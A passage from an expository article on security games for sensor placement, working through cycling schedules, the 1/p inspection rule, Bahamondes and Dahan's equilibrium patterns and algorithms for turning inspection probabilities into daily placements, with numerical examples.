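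If the defender tolerates this, an attack at v1 escapes with probability (1 − 0.9/3) × (1 − 0.5/3) × (1 − 0.4/3) = 0.506, so the detection probability is 0.494 instead of 0.6. With the fourth sensor still at v4, the expected number of undetected attacks rises from 5.4 to 6.14, which is worse than the 6.0 from moving all four sensors evenly over the whole network. The defender therefore has to draw the positions of all the sensors together.

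### Shifting the row of sensors

Lemma 1 of the 2022 paper by McCann and Dahan gives a simple way to build the random schedule. The first placement has sensor 1 at v1, sensor 2 at v2 and so on. Each later placement moves every sensor along by one node, except that a sensor at vk* goes back to v1. After k* shifts the sensors would be back where they started, so the list has k* placements. The defender uses each one with probability 1/k*.

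The details depend on how many sensors there are:

- If b1 is at most k*, all the sensors take part. Placement l, for l from 1 to k*, puts sensor j at node number l + j − 1, or at that number minus k* if it is larger than k*. When b1 is smaller than k*, some of the k* nodes are empty in each placement.
- If b1 is larger than k*, only the k* best sensors take part. Sensor k* + 1 stays at the next node after vk*, sensor k* + 2 at the one after that, and so on.

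In their 2025 paper, McCann and Dahan avoid the distinction by adding fictitious sensors of accuracy 0 until there are as many sensors as nodes. A node with a fictitious sensor counts as empty.

The method gives the detection probabilities that Theorem 1 requires. Before any subtraction, sensor j's node numbers are j, j + 1, …, j + k* − 1. These are k* consecutive whole numbers, so after the subtraction the sensor is at each of the first k* nodes in exactly one of the k* placements, and its probability of being there is 1/k*. Two sensors never share a node, because their numbers before the subtraction always differ by the same amount, which is less than k*. Adding up the accuracies therefore gives each of these nodes detection probability (λ1 + … + λk*)/k*, with 0 for any missing sensor.

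Cycling predates the game with unequal sensors. Dahan, Sela and Amin (2017), in *Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks*, used it for identical detectors that never miss. They prove by counting that it works. The n placements on a set of n nodes contain n × b1 detector positions in total, and the construction treats all nodes alike, so each node has a detector in b1 of the n placements. With unequal sensors, this count is not enough because it also matters which sensor a node has.

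### Four sensors and two sensors

Example 2 has five nodes with monitoring sets of 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1 components, and ten attacks. With four sensors, b1 is larger than k*, so the three best sensors cycle over v1, v2 and v3 and the fourth stays at v4. The entries below are the accuracies of the sensors at each node:

| Placement | Probability | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (v1, v2, v3, v4) | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | none |
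| (v2, v3, v1, v4) | 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | none |
| (v3, v1, v2, v4) | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | none |
| Average | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

The averages are the equilibrium detection probabilities. Out of the 501 possible placements on this network, the defender needs only three.

Suppose the defender has only the two best sensors, with accuracies 0.9 and 0.5. The value of k* is still 3, because it does not depend on the sensors. Lemma 1 gives the placements (v1, v2), (v2, v3) and (v3, v1), again with probability 1/3 each. Each of the first three nodes has detection probability (0.9 + 0.5)/3 = 0.467, and v4 and v5 never have a sensor. The three attacks on v4 and v5 therefore always go undetected, and each of the other seven goes undetected with probability 0.533. The expected number of undetected attacks is 3 + 7 × 0.533 = 6.73, which matches the value formula, 10 − 1.4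 × 7/3.

The order within each pair matters because it determines which node gets the better sensor. Suppose the defender used the same three pairs of nodes but always put the better sensor at the lower-numbered node. Each node would still have a sensor on two days out of three, but the detection probabilities would be 0.6 at v1, 0.467 at v2 and 0.333 at v3. The attacker would hit all four components at v3 and three at v2, which would raise the expected number of undetected attacks to 7.27.

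### The attacker's matching cycle

The second part of Lemma 1 constructs the attacker's equilibrium strategy in a similar way. The three attack plans from the previous section are an example. All three include three attacks at v4 and v5 and two at each of v1, v2 and v3, and the remaining attack rotates among the latter three nodes.

If c attacks are left over, they go to c consecutive nodes, and this block shifts along just as the row of sensors does. With eleven attacks in total, for example, the two left over would go to v1 and v2, then v2 and v3, then v3 and v1. Each node gets a leftover attack in c of the k* plans. It always has room for one because its monitoring set has at least L components, and L is not a whole number when attacks are left over, so the set must contain at least L rounded up.

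When nothing is left over, the attacker does not need to randomise. With nine attacks, placing two at each of the first four nodes and one at v5 is an equilibrium strategy. The defender still has to randomise, because otherwise the attacker could move the attacks to the weaker sensors.

McCann and Dahan's printed formula for the leftover appears to contain a mistake. It subtracts the six evenly spread attacks from the total of ten, but not the three attacks on v4 and v5. This gives a leftover of 4, and the resulting plans would contain twelve attacks, two more than the attacker has. Their worked example uses the correct leftover of 1.

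With four sensors, the two cycles together form a small game of three placements against three attack plans. The table gives the expected number of undetected attacks:

| Placement | Leftover attack at v1 | Leftover attack at v2 | Leftover attack at v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (v1, v2, v3, v4) | 5.1 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| (v2, v3, v1, v4) | 5.6 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| (v3, v1, v2, v4) | 5.5 | 5.6 | 5.1 |

Each row and each column averages 5.4, the value of the game. If either player draws from the cycle with equal probabilities, the expected payoff is the same whichever of the three options the other player picks.

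### Several groups of nodes

So far only one group of nodes has shared its sensors, but there can be several groups, each with its own sensors and detection probability. This can happen when attacks differ in damage, and a later section explains how to find the groups in that case. It can also happen when several small monitoring sets have the same size. For example, in the variant of Example 2 with nine attacks and one component each at v4 and v5, the method in the 2025 paper cycles the three best sensors over v1 to v3 and alternates the fourth between v4 and v5.

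The first group needs three arrangements with probability 1/3 each, and the second needs two with probability 1/2 each. The defender could achieve both by drawing the two arrangements independently, which gives 3 × 2 = 6 placements with probability 1/6 each. But the number of placements multiplies with every additional group, so groups of 2, 3, 5 and 7 nodes would give 210.

McCann and Dahan keep the number small by using a single random draw for all the groups, in what they call Algorithm 3. Take the interval from 0 to 1. For a group of three nodes, cut it at 1/3 and 2/3, and shift the group's sensors by one node at each cut. For a group of two nodes, cut it at 1/2 and do the same. With both groups there are cuts at 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, and these divide the interval into four pieces. Each piece corresponds to one placement, and its length is the probability of that placement:

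| Piece of the interval | Probability | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 1/3 | sensor 1 | sensor 2 | sensor 3 | sensor 4 | none |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | 1/6 | sensor 3 | sensor 1 | sensor 2 | sensor 4 | none |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/6 | sensor 3 | sensor 1 | sensor 2 | none | sensor 4 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 1/3 | sensor 2 | sensor 3 | sensor 1 | none | sensor 4 |

Sensor 1 is at v2 in the two middle pieces, with total probability 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. Sensor 4 is at v4 in the first two pieces, with total probability 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. The same check works for the other sensors. With the accuracies of Example 2, the detection probability is 0.6 at each of the first three nodes and 0.1 at v4 and v5. The table shifts the sensors in the same direction as Lemma 1. Algorithm 3 shifts them the other way but gives the same probabilities.

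The draw links the two groups, so sensor 4 is never at v5 when sensor 1 is at v1. This does no harm in the game, because each node's detection probability stays the same.

The number of placements is at most n − r + 1, where n is the number of nodes and r the number of groups. A group of g nodes makes g − 1 cuts inside the interval. The group sizes add up to n, so the r groups make at most n − r cuts, which divide the interval into at most n − r + 1 pieces. Here the bound is 5 − 2 + 1 = 4. For the groups of 2, 3, 5 and 7 nodes it is 17 − 4 + 1 = 14, compared with 210 placements for independent draws. The number is smaller than the bound when cuts coincide. For example, two groups of three nodes need three placements, although the bound is five.

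A node with a fixed sensor, or with none, counts as a group of its own and adds no cuts. The original Example 2 therefore has three groups, of 3, 1 and 1 nodes, and the bound is three placements, as in Lemma 1.

Cycling does not always give the shortest list of placements. With two identical sensors and four nodes, Lemma 1 gives four placements, but the defender could use only two by tossing a coin to decide whether to put the sensors on v1 and v2 or on v3 and v4. Each node has a sensor half the time in both cases.

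### Cycling is not a rota

"Cycling" describes how the defender writes the list of placements, not the order in which to use them. Using the three placements of Example 2 in turn, one each day, would give every sensor exactly the right share of time at every node, but an attacker who saw Monday's placement would know Tuesday's.

An attacker who knows the day's placement hits the components with no sensor first, then those with the weakest sensors. This gives 6.5 expected undetected attacks against the first and third placements and 6.6 against the second. The average is 6.53, slightly more than the 6.5 of the best fixed placement, so a rotation the attacker can predict is no better than leaving the sensors where they are. With only two sensors, the expected number of undetected attacks rises from 6.73 to 8.67 when the attacker can predict the placement.

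Shuffling the three placements and using each one once in every three-day block is only a partial remedy. An attacker who sees each placement by the end of the day knows nothing new on the first day of each block, but can rule out one placement on the second day and all but one on the third. The expected numbers of undetected attacks on the three days are 5.4, 5.92 and 6.53, an average of 5.95.

The defender should therefore draw each day's placement independently, using the same probabilities. An attacker who has recorded every past inspection then knows only those probabilities, and the equilibrium guarantee of 5.4 already allows for that. The same placement will come up on two successive days a third of the time, and avoiding these repeats would make the next placement easier to predict.

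The drawing period should be shorter than the time an attacker needs to observe where the sensors are and act on that information. If the sensors stay in place for a week, an attacker who finds them on Monday can use their locations until Sunday.

### What one sensor reveals about the others

Even with a fresh draw every day, a short list of placements can let an attacker infer the whole placement from one sensor. In Example 2, each sensor is at v1 in only one of the three placements, so an attacker who sees which sensor is there in the morning can work out where all the others are. If the attacker still has time to choose targets, the expected number of undetected attacks is again 6.53. The game excludes this by assuming that the attacker learns nothing about the day's placement.

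*Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (Xu, Dughmi and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem for patrols. In its example, two rangers protect four areas in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon, and their schedule mixes three patrol plans. An attacker who watches one particular area in the morning can always identify an area that will have no ranger in the afternoon. The paper also proves that defenders cannot remove the problem completely. If all resources are always in use, seeing whether a target is protected reduces the attacker's average uncertainty about the other targets, unless the attacker already knew the answer.

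Defenders can still reduce the leak, because many mixed strategies have the same marginal probabilities. Xu and colleagues recommend the one with the highest entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability. They tested it on random zero-sum games with 20 targets and 6 patrollers, where one target might reveal its status. A strategy designed for that leak did best when the defender knew which target it was, with the high-entropy strategy close behind, but the high-entropy strategy did better when the defender was wrong about the leak.

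The high-entropy strategy is hard to compute in general for patrols that have to travel from place to place, but easy for sensors that can go to any node, at least when every sensor in a group should spend equal time at every node. The defender shuffles the sensors within each group at random every day. Each sensor is still at each node of a group of g nodes with probability 1/g, so the detection probabilities and the value of the game do not change. A simple shuffle is not enough when the nodes need unequal probabilities, but *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) gives two methods of drawing from a very large set of placements with any achievable marginal probabilities.

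In Example 2, shuffling the three best sensors gives six possible placements, compared with three under cycling. An attacker who sees sensor 1 at v1 knows only that the other two are at v2 and v3 in some order. An attacker who always sees which sensor is at v1 can expect 6.15 undetected attacks under shuffling, compared with 6.53 under cycling. Shuffling therefore removes about a third of the increase in expected undetected attacks caused by the leak.

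Cycling has the advantage of using fewer placements. A group of ten nodes needs only 10, compared with up to 3,628,800 for shuffling, so a defender can check them all in advance, for example to make sure that staff can reach all the nodes in time. In Example 2, shuffling requires no more work each day than cycling, since both methods move two of the three sensors on average. A defender who can set up any placement at short notice has good reason to shuffle.

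### Running and auditing the draw

For a defender who cycles, the daily procedure is short:

1. Shortly before the period starts, draw a number u between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.
2. For each group of g nodes, multiply u by g and round down. The result is the shift t for that group.
3. Move each sensor t places along from its starting position in the group. If it passes the last node, continue from the first.
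4. Record the placement, and keep the record secret until the period is over.

If u = 0.4, for example, the group of three nodes has a shift of 1, because 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and the group of two has a shift of 0, because 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, which gives the second placement in the table for two groups. The defender could also choose from that table by rolling an ordinary die, using the first placement for a 1 or 2, the second for a 3, the third for a 4, and the fourth for a 5 or 6. If the defender uses a computer, the attacker must not be able to reproduce its random numbers, because someone who knows the program and its starting value can calculate every future placement.

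An auditor can check the list of placements before anyone uses it. No placement may put two sensors at one node, and the probabilities must sum to 1. The average accuracy in each node's column must equal the target detection probability. The detection probabilities of all the nodes must add up to the total accuracy of the sensors, which in Example 2 is 3 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 2.0. Finally, the auditor can calculate the expected number of undetected attacks when the ten least protected components are attacked, and confirm that it is 5.4.

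In a 300-day log of past placements, each of the three placements should occur about 100 times, and a count between 84 and 116 is unremarkable. A fixed rotation would also pass this test, with exactly 100 of each, so the auditor should look at successive days too. There are nine possible pairs of one day's placement and the next, and each should occur about equally often. A rotation uses only three of the nine and never repeats a placement on successive days. In 30 fair draws, the chance of no such repeat is (2/3)^29, or less than 1 in 100,000. No check of the log can show whether the attacker has the computer's starting value, because the placements look random either way.

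Small errors in the frequencies do much less harm than a predictable order. If the three placements had probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 instead of 1/3 each, the detection probabilities at the first three nodes would be 0.63, 0.59 and 0.58. An attacker who knew this could raise the expected number of undetected attacks from 5.4 to 5.51. An attacker who could predict the order could raise it to 6.53, an increase about ten times as large.

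## Placing sensors when accuracy depends on the node

Cycling works when each sensor is equally accurate at every node, but accuracy often depends more on the node than on the sensor. Features of a warehouse can make drug-sniffing dogs less effective, and background noise at one junction of a gas network can hide a burst that the same sensor would detect at another junction. Suppose the defender's b1 sensors are identical but each node vi has its own detection rate pi, the probability that a sensor there detects an attack on any component in that node's monitoring set. The monitoring sets are still disjoint, and a node can still hold only one sensor.

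Let qi be the probability that vi has a sensor on a given day. The detection probability of the node is then pi × qi. If the attacker makes ai attacks there on average, the expected number of undetected attacks is

U = Σ over nodes i of ai × (1 − pi × qi)

Each qi is at most 1, and they sum to at most b1. As before, each ai is at most mi, the size of the monitoring set, and they sum to at most b2. The attacker prefers nodes with a low detection probability pi × qi. The defender prefers nodes with a high yield pi × ai, the average number of attacks a sensor there would detect.

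### The 1/p rule

The simplest case has one sensor and one attack. Gal and Casas (2014), in *Succession of hide-seek and pursuit-evasion at heterogeneous locations*, solved it as a game between a predator and its prey. The prey hides in one of several places, the predator searches some of them, and the prey's chance of escaping once the predator has spotted it varies from place to place. If the predator searches only one place, the prey should hide so that all places are equally attractive to search. For sensors, this means that both players choose node vi with probability

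qi = ai = (1/pi) / (1/p1 + 1/p2 + … + 1/pn)

Multiplying by pi cancels the numerator, so every node has the same detection probability and the same yield, 1 / (1/p1 + … + 1/pn). Neither player can gain by favouring any node, so the pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

The defender inspects a node more often when the sensor is less accurate there, because only extra visits can make up for a low detection rate.

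Bahamondes and Dahan (2023), in *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection*, use a network of six nodes on which the differences are large. Their paper shows the detection rates only in its figures, but Bahamondes Pizarro (2024), in *Strategic Resource Coordination for Detecting Illegal Activity*, lists them:

| Node | Components (m) | Detection rate (p) | p × m | Inspection probability with one sensor and one attack |
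|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 2 | 1/8 | 0.25 | 0.434 |
| v2 | 2 | 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.217 |
| v3 | 4 | 1/3 | 1.33 | 0.163 |
| v4 | 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.054 |
| v5 | 3 | 4/5 | 2.40 | 0.068 |
| v6 | 5 | 5/6 | 4.17 | 0.065 |

The values of 1/p add up to 18.45, so the defender detects the attack with probability 1/18.45, or 5.4 per cent, whichever node is attacked. If the defender inspected all six nodes equally often, an attack at v1 would be detected with a probability of only 2.1 per cent. The defender needs to place a sensor at v4, where a sensor never misses an attack, on about one day in eighteen.

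The same rule appears in von Neumann's 1953 hide-and-seek game. The hider chooses an entry in a table of positive numbers and pays the seeker that number if the seeker picks the entry's row or column. To find a good strategy, the hider first selects one entry from each row, no two in the same column, so that the sum of 1/entry is as large as possible. The hider then chooses among these entries with probabilities proportional to 1/entry.

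In a table with 0.5 and 1 in the top row and 0.25 and 0.5 in the bottom row, the reciprocals of the two 0.5 entries sum to 2 + 2 = 4, while those of 1 and 0.25 sum to 1 + 4 = 5. The hider therefore uses the entry 1 with probability 1/5 and the entry 0.25 with probability 4/5. Each row and each column contains exactly one of these two entries, so the seeker wins 1/5 on average whichever row or column they pick.

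Selecting the entries is an assignment problem, like matching workers to jobs. Flood (1968) recounts in *The Hide and Seek Game of von Neumann* that von Neumann used it to calculate the hider's strategies. Flood then found a simpler method that gives both players' strategies. Rows and columns cross, so the monitoring sets in von Neumann's game are not disjoint.

### Where the rule breaks down

With b1 sensors, we can multiply each single-sensor inspection probability by b1, provided b1 is at most the lowest detection rate times the sum of 1/p. On the six-node network this limit is 18.45/8 = 2.31, so the rule works for two sensors and gives v1 an inspection probability of 0.87. With three sensors, that probability would be 1.30, which is impossible.

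Gal and Casas found a threshold of this kind for the number of places a predator can search. Above it, the prey should stop randomising and always hide where it is most likely to escape after being spotted. With three sensors and one attack on the six-node network, the attacker always attacks v1, the defender always has a sensor there, and the attack succeeds with probability 7/8.

*Two hide-search games with rapid strategies for multiple parallel searches* (Creasey, 2022) gives a formula that covers both cases when there is one hider. If all attacks do equal damage, the value of the game is the larger of 1 − b1/(1/p1 + … + 1/pn) and 1 minus the lowest detection rate. Here these are 0.837 and 0.875, so the value is 0.875. The defender cannot reach 0.837 because that would require inspecting v1 with probability greater than 1.

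The attacker also faces a limit, and can follow the 1/p rule only while b2 is at most the sum of 1/p times the smallest value of p × m, here 18.45 × 0.25 = 4.61. With five attacks, the rule would put 5 × 8/18.45 = 2.17 of them at v1, which has only two components.

The two limits imply opposite placements. If the defender can't inspect a node often enough, the attacker is drawn to it, so it should have a permanent sensor. If the attacker can't put enough attacks at a node, a sensor there detects too little to justify placing it. Both descriptions fit v1, which has the lowest detection rate and the lowest p × m.

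In a 2024 paper in *Decision Analysis*, Bahamondes and Dahan solve the game whenever there are fewer attacks than components and fewer sensors than nodes. They find three equilibrium patterns and illustrate each on the six-node network.

### Three sensors and seven attacks

In this example, the defender ignores v1, always inspects v2 and divides the other two sensors among the remaining four nodes by the 1/p rule. The attacker hits every component at v1 and v2 and spreads the other three attacks over the remaining nodes, also by the 1/p rule. (The caption in the preprint gives six attacks, but the numbers are for seven.)

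| Node | Inspection probability | Detection probability | Expected attacks | Yield of a sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.25 |
| v2 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| v3 | 0.930 | 0.310 | 1.395 | 0.465 |
| v4 | 0.310 | 0.310 | 0.465 | 0.465 |
| v5 | 0.388 | 0.310 | 0.581 | 0.465 |
| v6 | 0.372 | 0.310 | 0.558 | 0.465 |

The last column shows why the defender accepts this. A sensor at v1 would detect only 0.25 attacks on average, even though the attacker hits everything there. A sensor at v2 would detect 0.5, and one at any of the other four nodes would detect 0.465. Placing one sensor at v2 and two among those four nodes therefore detects 0.5 + 2 × 0.465 = 1.43 attacks on average, and no other placement detects more.

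The attacker instead chooses targets by their detection probabilities. Attacks at v1 always go undetected, and those at v2 go undetected three times in four, because even a permanent sensor there detects only a quarter of them. The attacker therefore fills these two sets first, with two attacks in each. The remaining three attacks can go to any of the other four nodes, where each goes undetected with probability 0.690. The expected number of undetected attacks is 2 + 2 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.690 = 5.57, or exactly 5 + 49/86.

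Randomising makes a clear difference here. The best fixed placement puts the sensors at v3, v5 and v6, which leaves six components unwatched. An attacker who knows the placement attacks all six and one component at v3, and an expected 6.67 attacks go undetected.

In general, under this pattern the defender ignores the nodes with the lowest p × m and always inspects any of the rest whose detection rates are too low to reach the common detection probability. The defender divides the other sensors among the remaining nodes in proportion to 1/p.

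### Five sensors and six attacks

When the attacks are few and the sensors many, the defender need not ignore any node and may not even need every sensor. Bahamondes and Dahan's example has six sensors and six attacks. Six sensors are outside the range of their theorem, because the defender could simply put one at every node, but five give the same value:

| Node | Inspection probability | Detection probability | Expected attacks | Yield of a sensor |
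|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 1 | 0.125 | 2 | 0.25 |
| v2 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| v3 | 1 | 0.333 | 2 | 0.667 |
| v4 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| v5 | 0.417 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| v6 | 0.4 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |

The attacker hits the components with the lowest detection rates, two each at v1, v2 and v3. The defender always has sensors at these three nodes and cannot protect them any better. The defender then only has to keep the attacker from moving to v4, v5 or v6, and making those nodes as safe as v3 is enough. The expected number of undetected attacks is 2 × 7/8 + 2 × 3/4 + 2 × 2/3, or 4 + 7/12.

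The inspection probabilities add up to 4.15, so a defender never needs a sixth sensor and needs a fifth on only 15 per cent of days. With four sensors the value would be 4.62, so the fifth reduces the expected number of undetected attacks by less than 0.04. Bahamondes Pizarro reworks the example with five sensors and three attacks. All the attacks then go to v1 and v2, the value is 2.5, and four sensors are enough.

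In the game with unequal sensors and equal nodes, the defender always uses every sensor because the attacker may attack any node. Here the attacker avoids the nodes where sensors are reliable, so an extra sensor there detects nothing. The spare sensor might help as a second sensor at v1, but the rules of the game forbid this. If the two sensors missed attacks independently, they would detect an attack there with probability 1 − (7/8)² = 0.234, compared with 0.125 for one sensor. But if conditions at the node cause the misses, both sensors will probably miss the same attacks.

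### Four sensors and ten attacks

The remaining pattern arises when the defender ignores some nodes but still has sensor time left after protecting the others as well as their detection rates allow. With four sensors and ten attacks, the equilibrium is:

| Node | Inspection probability | Detection probability | Expected attacks | Yield of a sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.25 |
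| v2 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 2 | 0.5 |
| v3 | 1 | 0.333 | 4 | 1.333 |
| v4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| v6 | 0.96 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The defender always inspects v3 and v5. The detection probability at v5 can't exceed its detection rate of 0.8, so raising v4 or v6 above 0.8 would only divert the attacker to v5. Inspecting v3 and v5 takes two sensors, and bringing v4 and v6 up to 0.8 takes another 1.76. The remaining 0.24 of a sensor goes to v2, which has the higher p × m of the two nodes that the defender would otherwise ignore.

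The attacker hits every component at v1, v2 and v3, which takes eight attacks. The other two attacks go to v4, v5 and v6, where every attack has the same chance of success. The attacker sends just enough to v4 and v6 to give them the same yield as v2, so the defender has no reason to move sensor time between them and v2. The rest go to v5, which already has a permanent sensor. The value is 2 + 2 × 0.94 + 4 × 2/3 + 2 × 0.2 = 6 + 71/75, or about 6.95.

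### Finding the pattern

To find the right pattern for given numbers of sensors and attacks, we number the nodes in increasing order of p × m, as in the tables. We then try ignoring the first i nodes, starting with i = 0, and rank the others from least to most reliable. R(k) is the sum of 1/p over these ranked nodes, excluding the k least reliable.

1. Find the largest k for which k + p(k) × R(k) < b1, where p(k) is the detection rate of the k-th least reliable node and p(0) = 0. The left side is the number of sensors needed to inspect k nodes permanently and make all the more reliable ones as safe as the best of these.
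2. Add up the components at the i ignored nodes and the k permanently inspected ones, and call the total F. Calculate the upper threshold F + R(k) × p × m, using the value of p × m for node i + 1. If b2 exceeds this threshold, increase i by 1 and start again.
3. Otherwise i is correct. Calculate the lower threshold in the same way, but with p × m for node i, or with 0 if i = 0.

If b2 is above the lower threshold, the equilibrium follows the seven-attack example. Each node outside the two special groups is inspected with probability (b1 − k)/(p × R(k)) and receives (b2 − F)/(p × R(k)) attacks on average. If b2 is at or below the lower threshold, the equilibrium follows the six-attack example when i = 0 and the ten-attack example when i > 0.

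For three sensors and seven attacks, i = 0 gives k = 1, because 1 + 10.45/8 = 2.31 is below 3 and 2 + 6.45/4 = 3.61 is above 3. The upper threshold is 2 + 10.45 × 0.25 = 4.61, which is less than seven, so the defender must ignore at least one node. With i = 1, k is again 1 and F is 4. The lower threshold is 4 + 6.45 × 0.25 = 5.61 and the upper threshold is 4 + 6.45 × 0.5 = 7.23. The number of attacks, seven, lies between them, so the defender ignores only v1.

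The two patterns with b2 at or below the lower threshold also depend on ℓ, the number of unreliable sets that the attacker can fill. It is the largest ℓ for which b2 exceeds the total number of components at the i ignored nodes and the ℓ least reliable others, plus R(ℓ) × p × m for node i. The defender permanently inspects the ℓ + 1 least reliable nodes and makes the more reliable ones as safe as the most reliable of these. If i is at least 1, node i gets the remaining sensor time. With four sensors and ten attacks, i = 2 and ℓ = 1, so the permanent sensors are at v3 and v5.

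Bahamondes and Dahan prove that these formulas describe every equilibrium except in borderline cases, such as ties between nodes. For three sensors on the six-node network, they give the following schedules:

| Number of attacks | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 | Expected undetected attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.88 to 3.37 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 4.15 |
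| 6 or 7 | 0 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 4.88 to 5.57 |
| 8 or 9 | 0 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 6.24 to 6.91 |
| 10 to 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 7.51 to 8.35 |
| 13 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.96 | 8.68 |
| 14 to 17 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 | 8.88 to 9.38 |

The defender always inspects v1 when the attacker has at most four attacks, and never inspects it when the attacker has six or more. An attacker with few attacks can concentrate on the nodes where sensors work badly, so the defender has to watch them. An attacker with many attacks runs out of such nodes and has to attack the larger and more reliable ones, where each sensor detects more.

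A poor estimate of b2 can therefore lead the defender to place sensors at the wrong nodes. A defender who uses the schedule for one to four attacks but faces ten can expect 8.22 undetected attacks instead of 7.51. A defender who uses the schedule for ten to twelve attacks but faces one leaves v1 and v2 unmonitored, so the attack succeeds with probability 1 instead of the 0.88 under the right schedule.

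### Turning unequal probabilities into placements

The defender still needs a list of daily placements that produces these inspection probabilities. Cycling can't produce such a list, because it gives every node in a group the same share of each sensor's time. Bahamondes and Dahan use a more general algorithm, which extends one that Dziubiński and Roy published in 2018 for a hide-and-seek game with perfect detection. In their game, each location holds at most one item and the players always use all their resources. The extension allows several attacks at one node and days on which some sensors stay idle.

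The algorithm fills up the probability one placement at a time. At the start, the unassigned probability is 1 and each node needs its full inspection probability. The steps are:

1. Choose the b1 nodes with the greatest remaining needs, or all the nodes that still need inspection if there are fewer than b1.
2. Find the smallest remaining need among the chosen nodes. Also subtract the largest remaining need among the other nodes from the unassigned probability. Give the placement the smaller of these two numbers as its probability.
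3. Subtract this probability from the need of every chosen node and from the unassigned probability.
4. Repeat until every node needs either nothing or all the unassigned probability. The nodes in the latter group form the last placement, which takes all the probability that is left.

Step 2 keeps the placement's probability from exceeding the smallest need among the chosen nodes, because otherwise one of them would be inspected too much. The other limit ensures that enough probability remains to inspect each of the nodes left out.

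Take three nodes with detection rates 0.4375, 0.5 and 0.7, two sensors and one attack. The 1/p rule gives inspection probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, all below 1, so both players can follow it. The algorithm then runs as follows:

| Unassigned probability | Need of node 1 | Need of node 2 | Need of node 3 | Nodes chosen | Probability of the placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 and 2 | 0.5 |
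| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 and 3 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 and 3 | 0.2 |

In the first row, nodes 1 and 2 could share a placement with probability up to 0.7, but node 3 needs a sensor on half of all days, so the algorithm gives that placement probability 0.5. Every later placement must then include node 3. The detection probabilities are 0.4375 × 0.8, 0.5 × 0.7 and 0.7 × 0.5, which all equal 0.35. An attack therefore succeeds with probability 0.65 at any of the three nodes.

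Each round settles at least one more node, which then appears in all remaining placements or in none. With n nodes there are at most n rounds and one final placement, so the list has at most n + 1 placements. If the inspection probabilities add to exactly b1, n placements are enough, because the last two unsettled nodes always settle together.

For three sensors and seven attacks on the six-node network, the algorithm needs only four placements:

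| Nodes with sensors | Probability |
|---|---|
| v2, v3, v5 | 50/129 = 0.388 |
| v2, v3, v6 | 39/129 = 0.302 |
| v2, v3, v4 | 31/129 = 0.240 |
| v2, v4, v6 | 9/129 = 0.070 |

Bahamondes Pizarro lists the same four. For the example with four sensors and ten attacks, the dissertation includes an extra placement with probability 13/43, which brings the total probability above 1. This placement seems to be left over from the schedule above, where the same probability appears as 39/129. Without it, the three remaining placements have probabilities 0.76, 0.2 and 0.04 and produce the correct inspection probabilities.

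When the inspection probabilities add up to less than b1, the algorithm may use every sensor on some days and leave several idle on others. A defender who wants to keep a sensor permanently in store should run the algorithm with the total rounded up to a whole number of sensors. With five sensors and three attacks on the six-node network, the total is 3.61, so the defender can run the algorithm with four sensors and store the fifth.

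The attacker can use the same algorithm. For example, if the attacker needs an average of 1.395 attacks at v3, every plan includes one attack there, and the algorithm determines which plans include a second. Bahamondes and Dahan show that the time needed to find the equilibrium and build both lists grows only with the square of the number of nodes.

Creasey draws each day's set of sites directly, through a series of weighted random choices, so no list is needed. This suits video games, where a program has to choose destinations for many characters within milliseconds. The drawback for a defender, as with shuffling, is that there is no short list to audit.

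## Computing an equilibrium when several nodes watch the same component

A long pipeline may run past several compressor stations, and a drone based at any of them could spot a leak. Bahamondes and Dahan point out that smuggling has the same structure, with the road segments where police can set up a checkpoint as nodes and whole routes as components, so each route passes many nodes. When monitoring sets overlap like this, the nodes' inspection probabilities alone no longer determine how well a component is protected. Protection also depends on which nodes have sensors on the same day, so the defender has to decide that too.

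### Why inspection probabilities are not enough

Suppose two nodes watch the same component, each with a detection rate of 0.8, and the defender inspects each node on half of the days. Even with these inspection probabilities fixed, the chance that an attack escapes depends on how often both nodes are inspected on the same day. If they never are, exactly one is inspected every day, and an attack escapes with probability 0.2. If they are always inspected together, an attack escapes with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 on half of the days and with certainty on the rest, an average of 0.52. If the defender decides independently whether to inspect each node, the probability is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

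In general, if the defender inspects the two nodes with probabilities q1 and q2, and both on the same day with probability t, an attack escapes with probability

1 − p1 × q1 − p2 × q2 + p1 × p2 × t

The last term does not arise when the monitoring sets are disjoint. Here it ranges from 0 to 0.32, depending only on how the defender combines the sensors. For a component watched by three nodes, the calculation would also include the probability that all three have a sensor.

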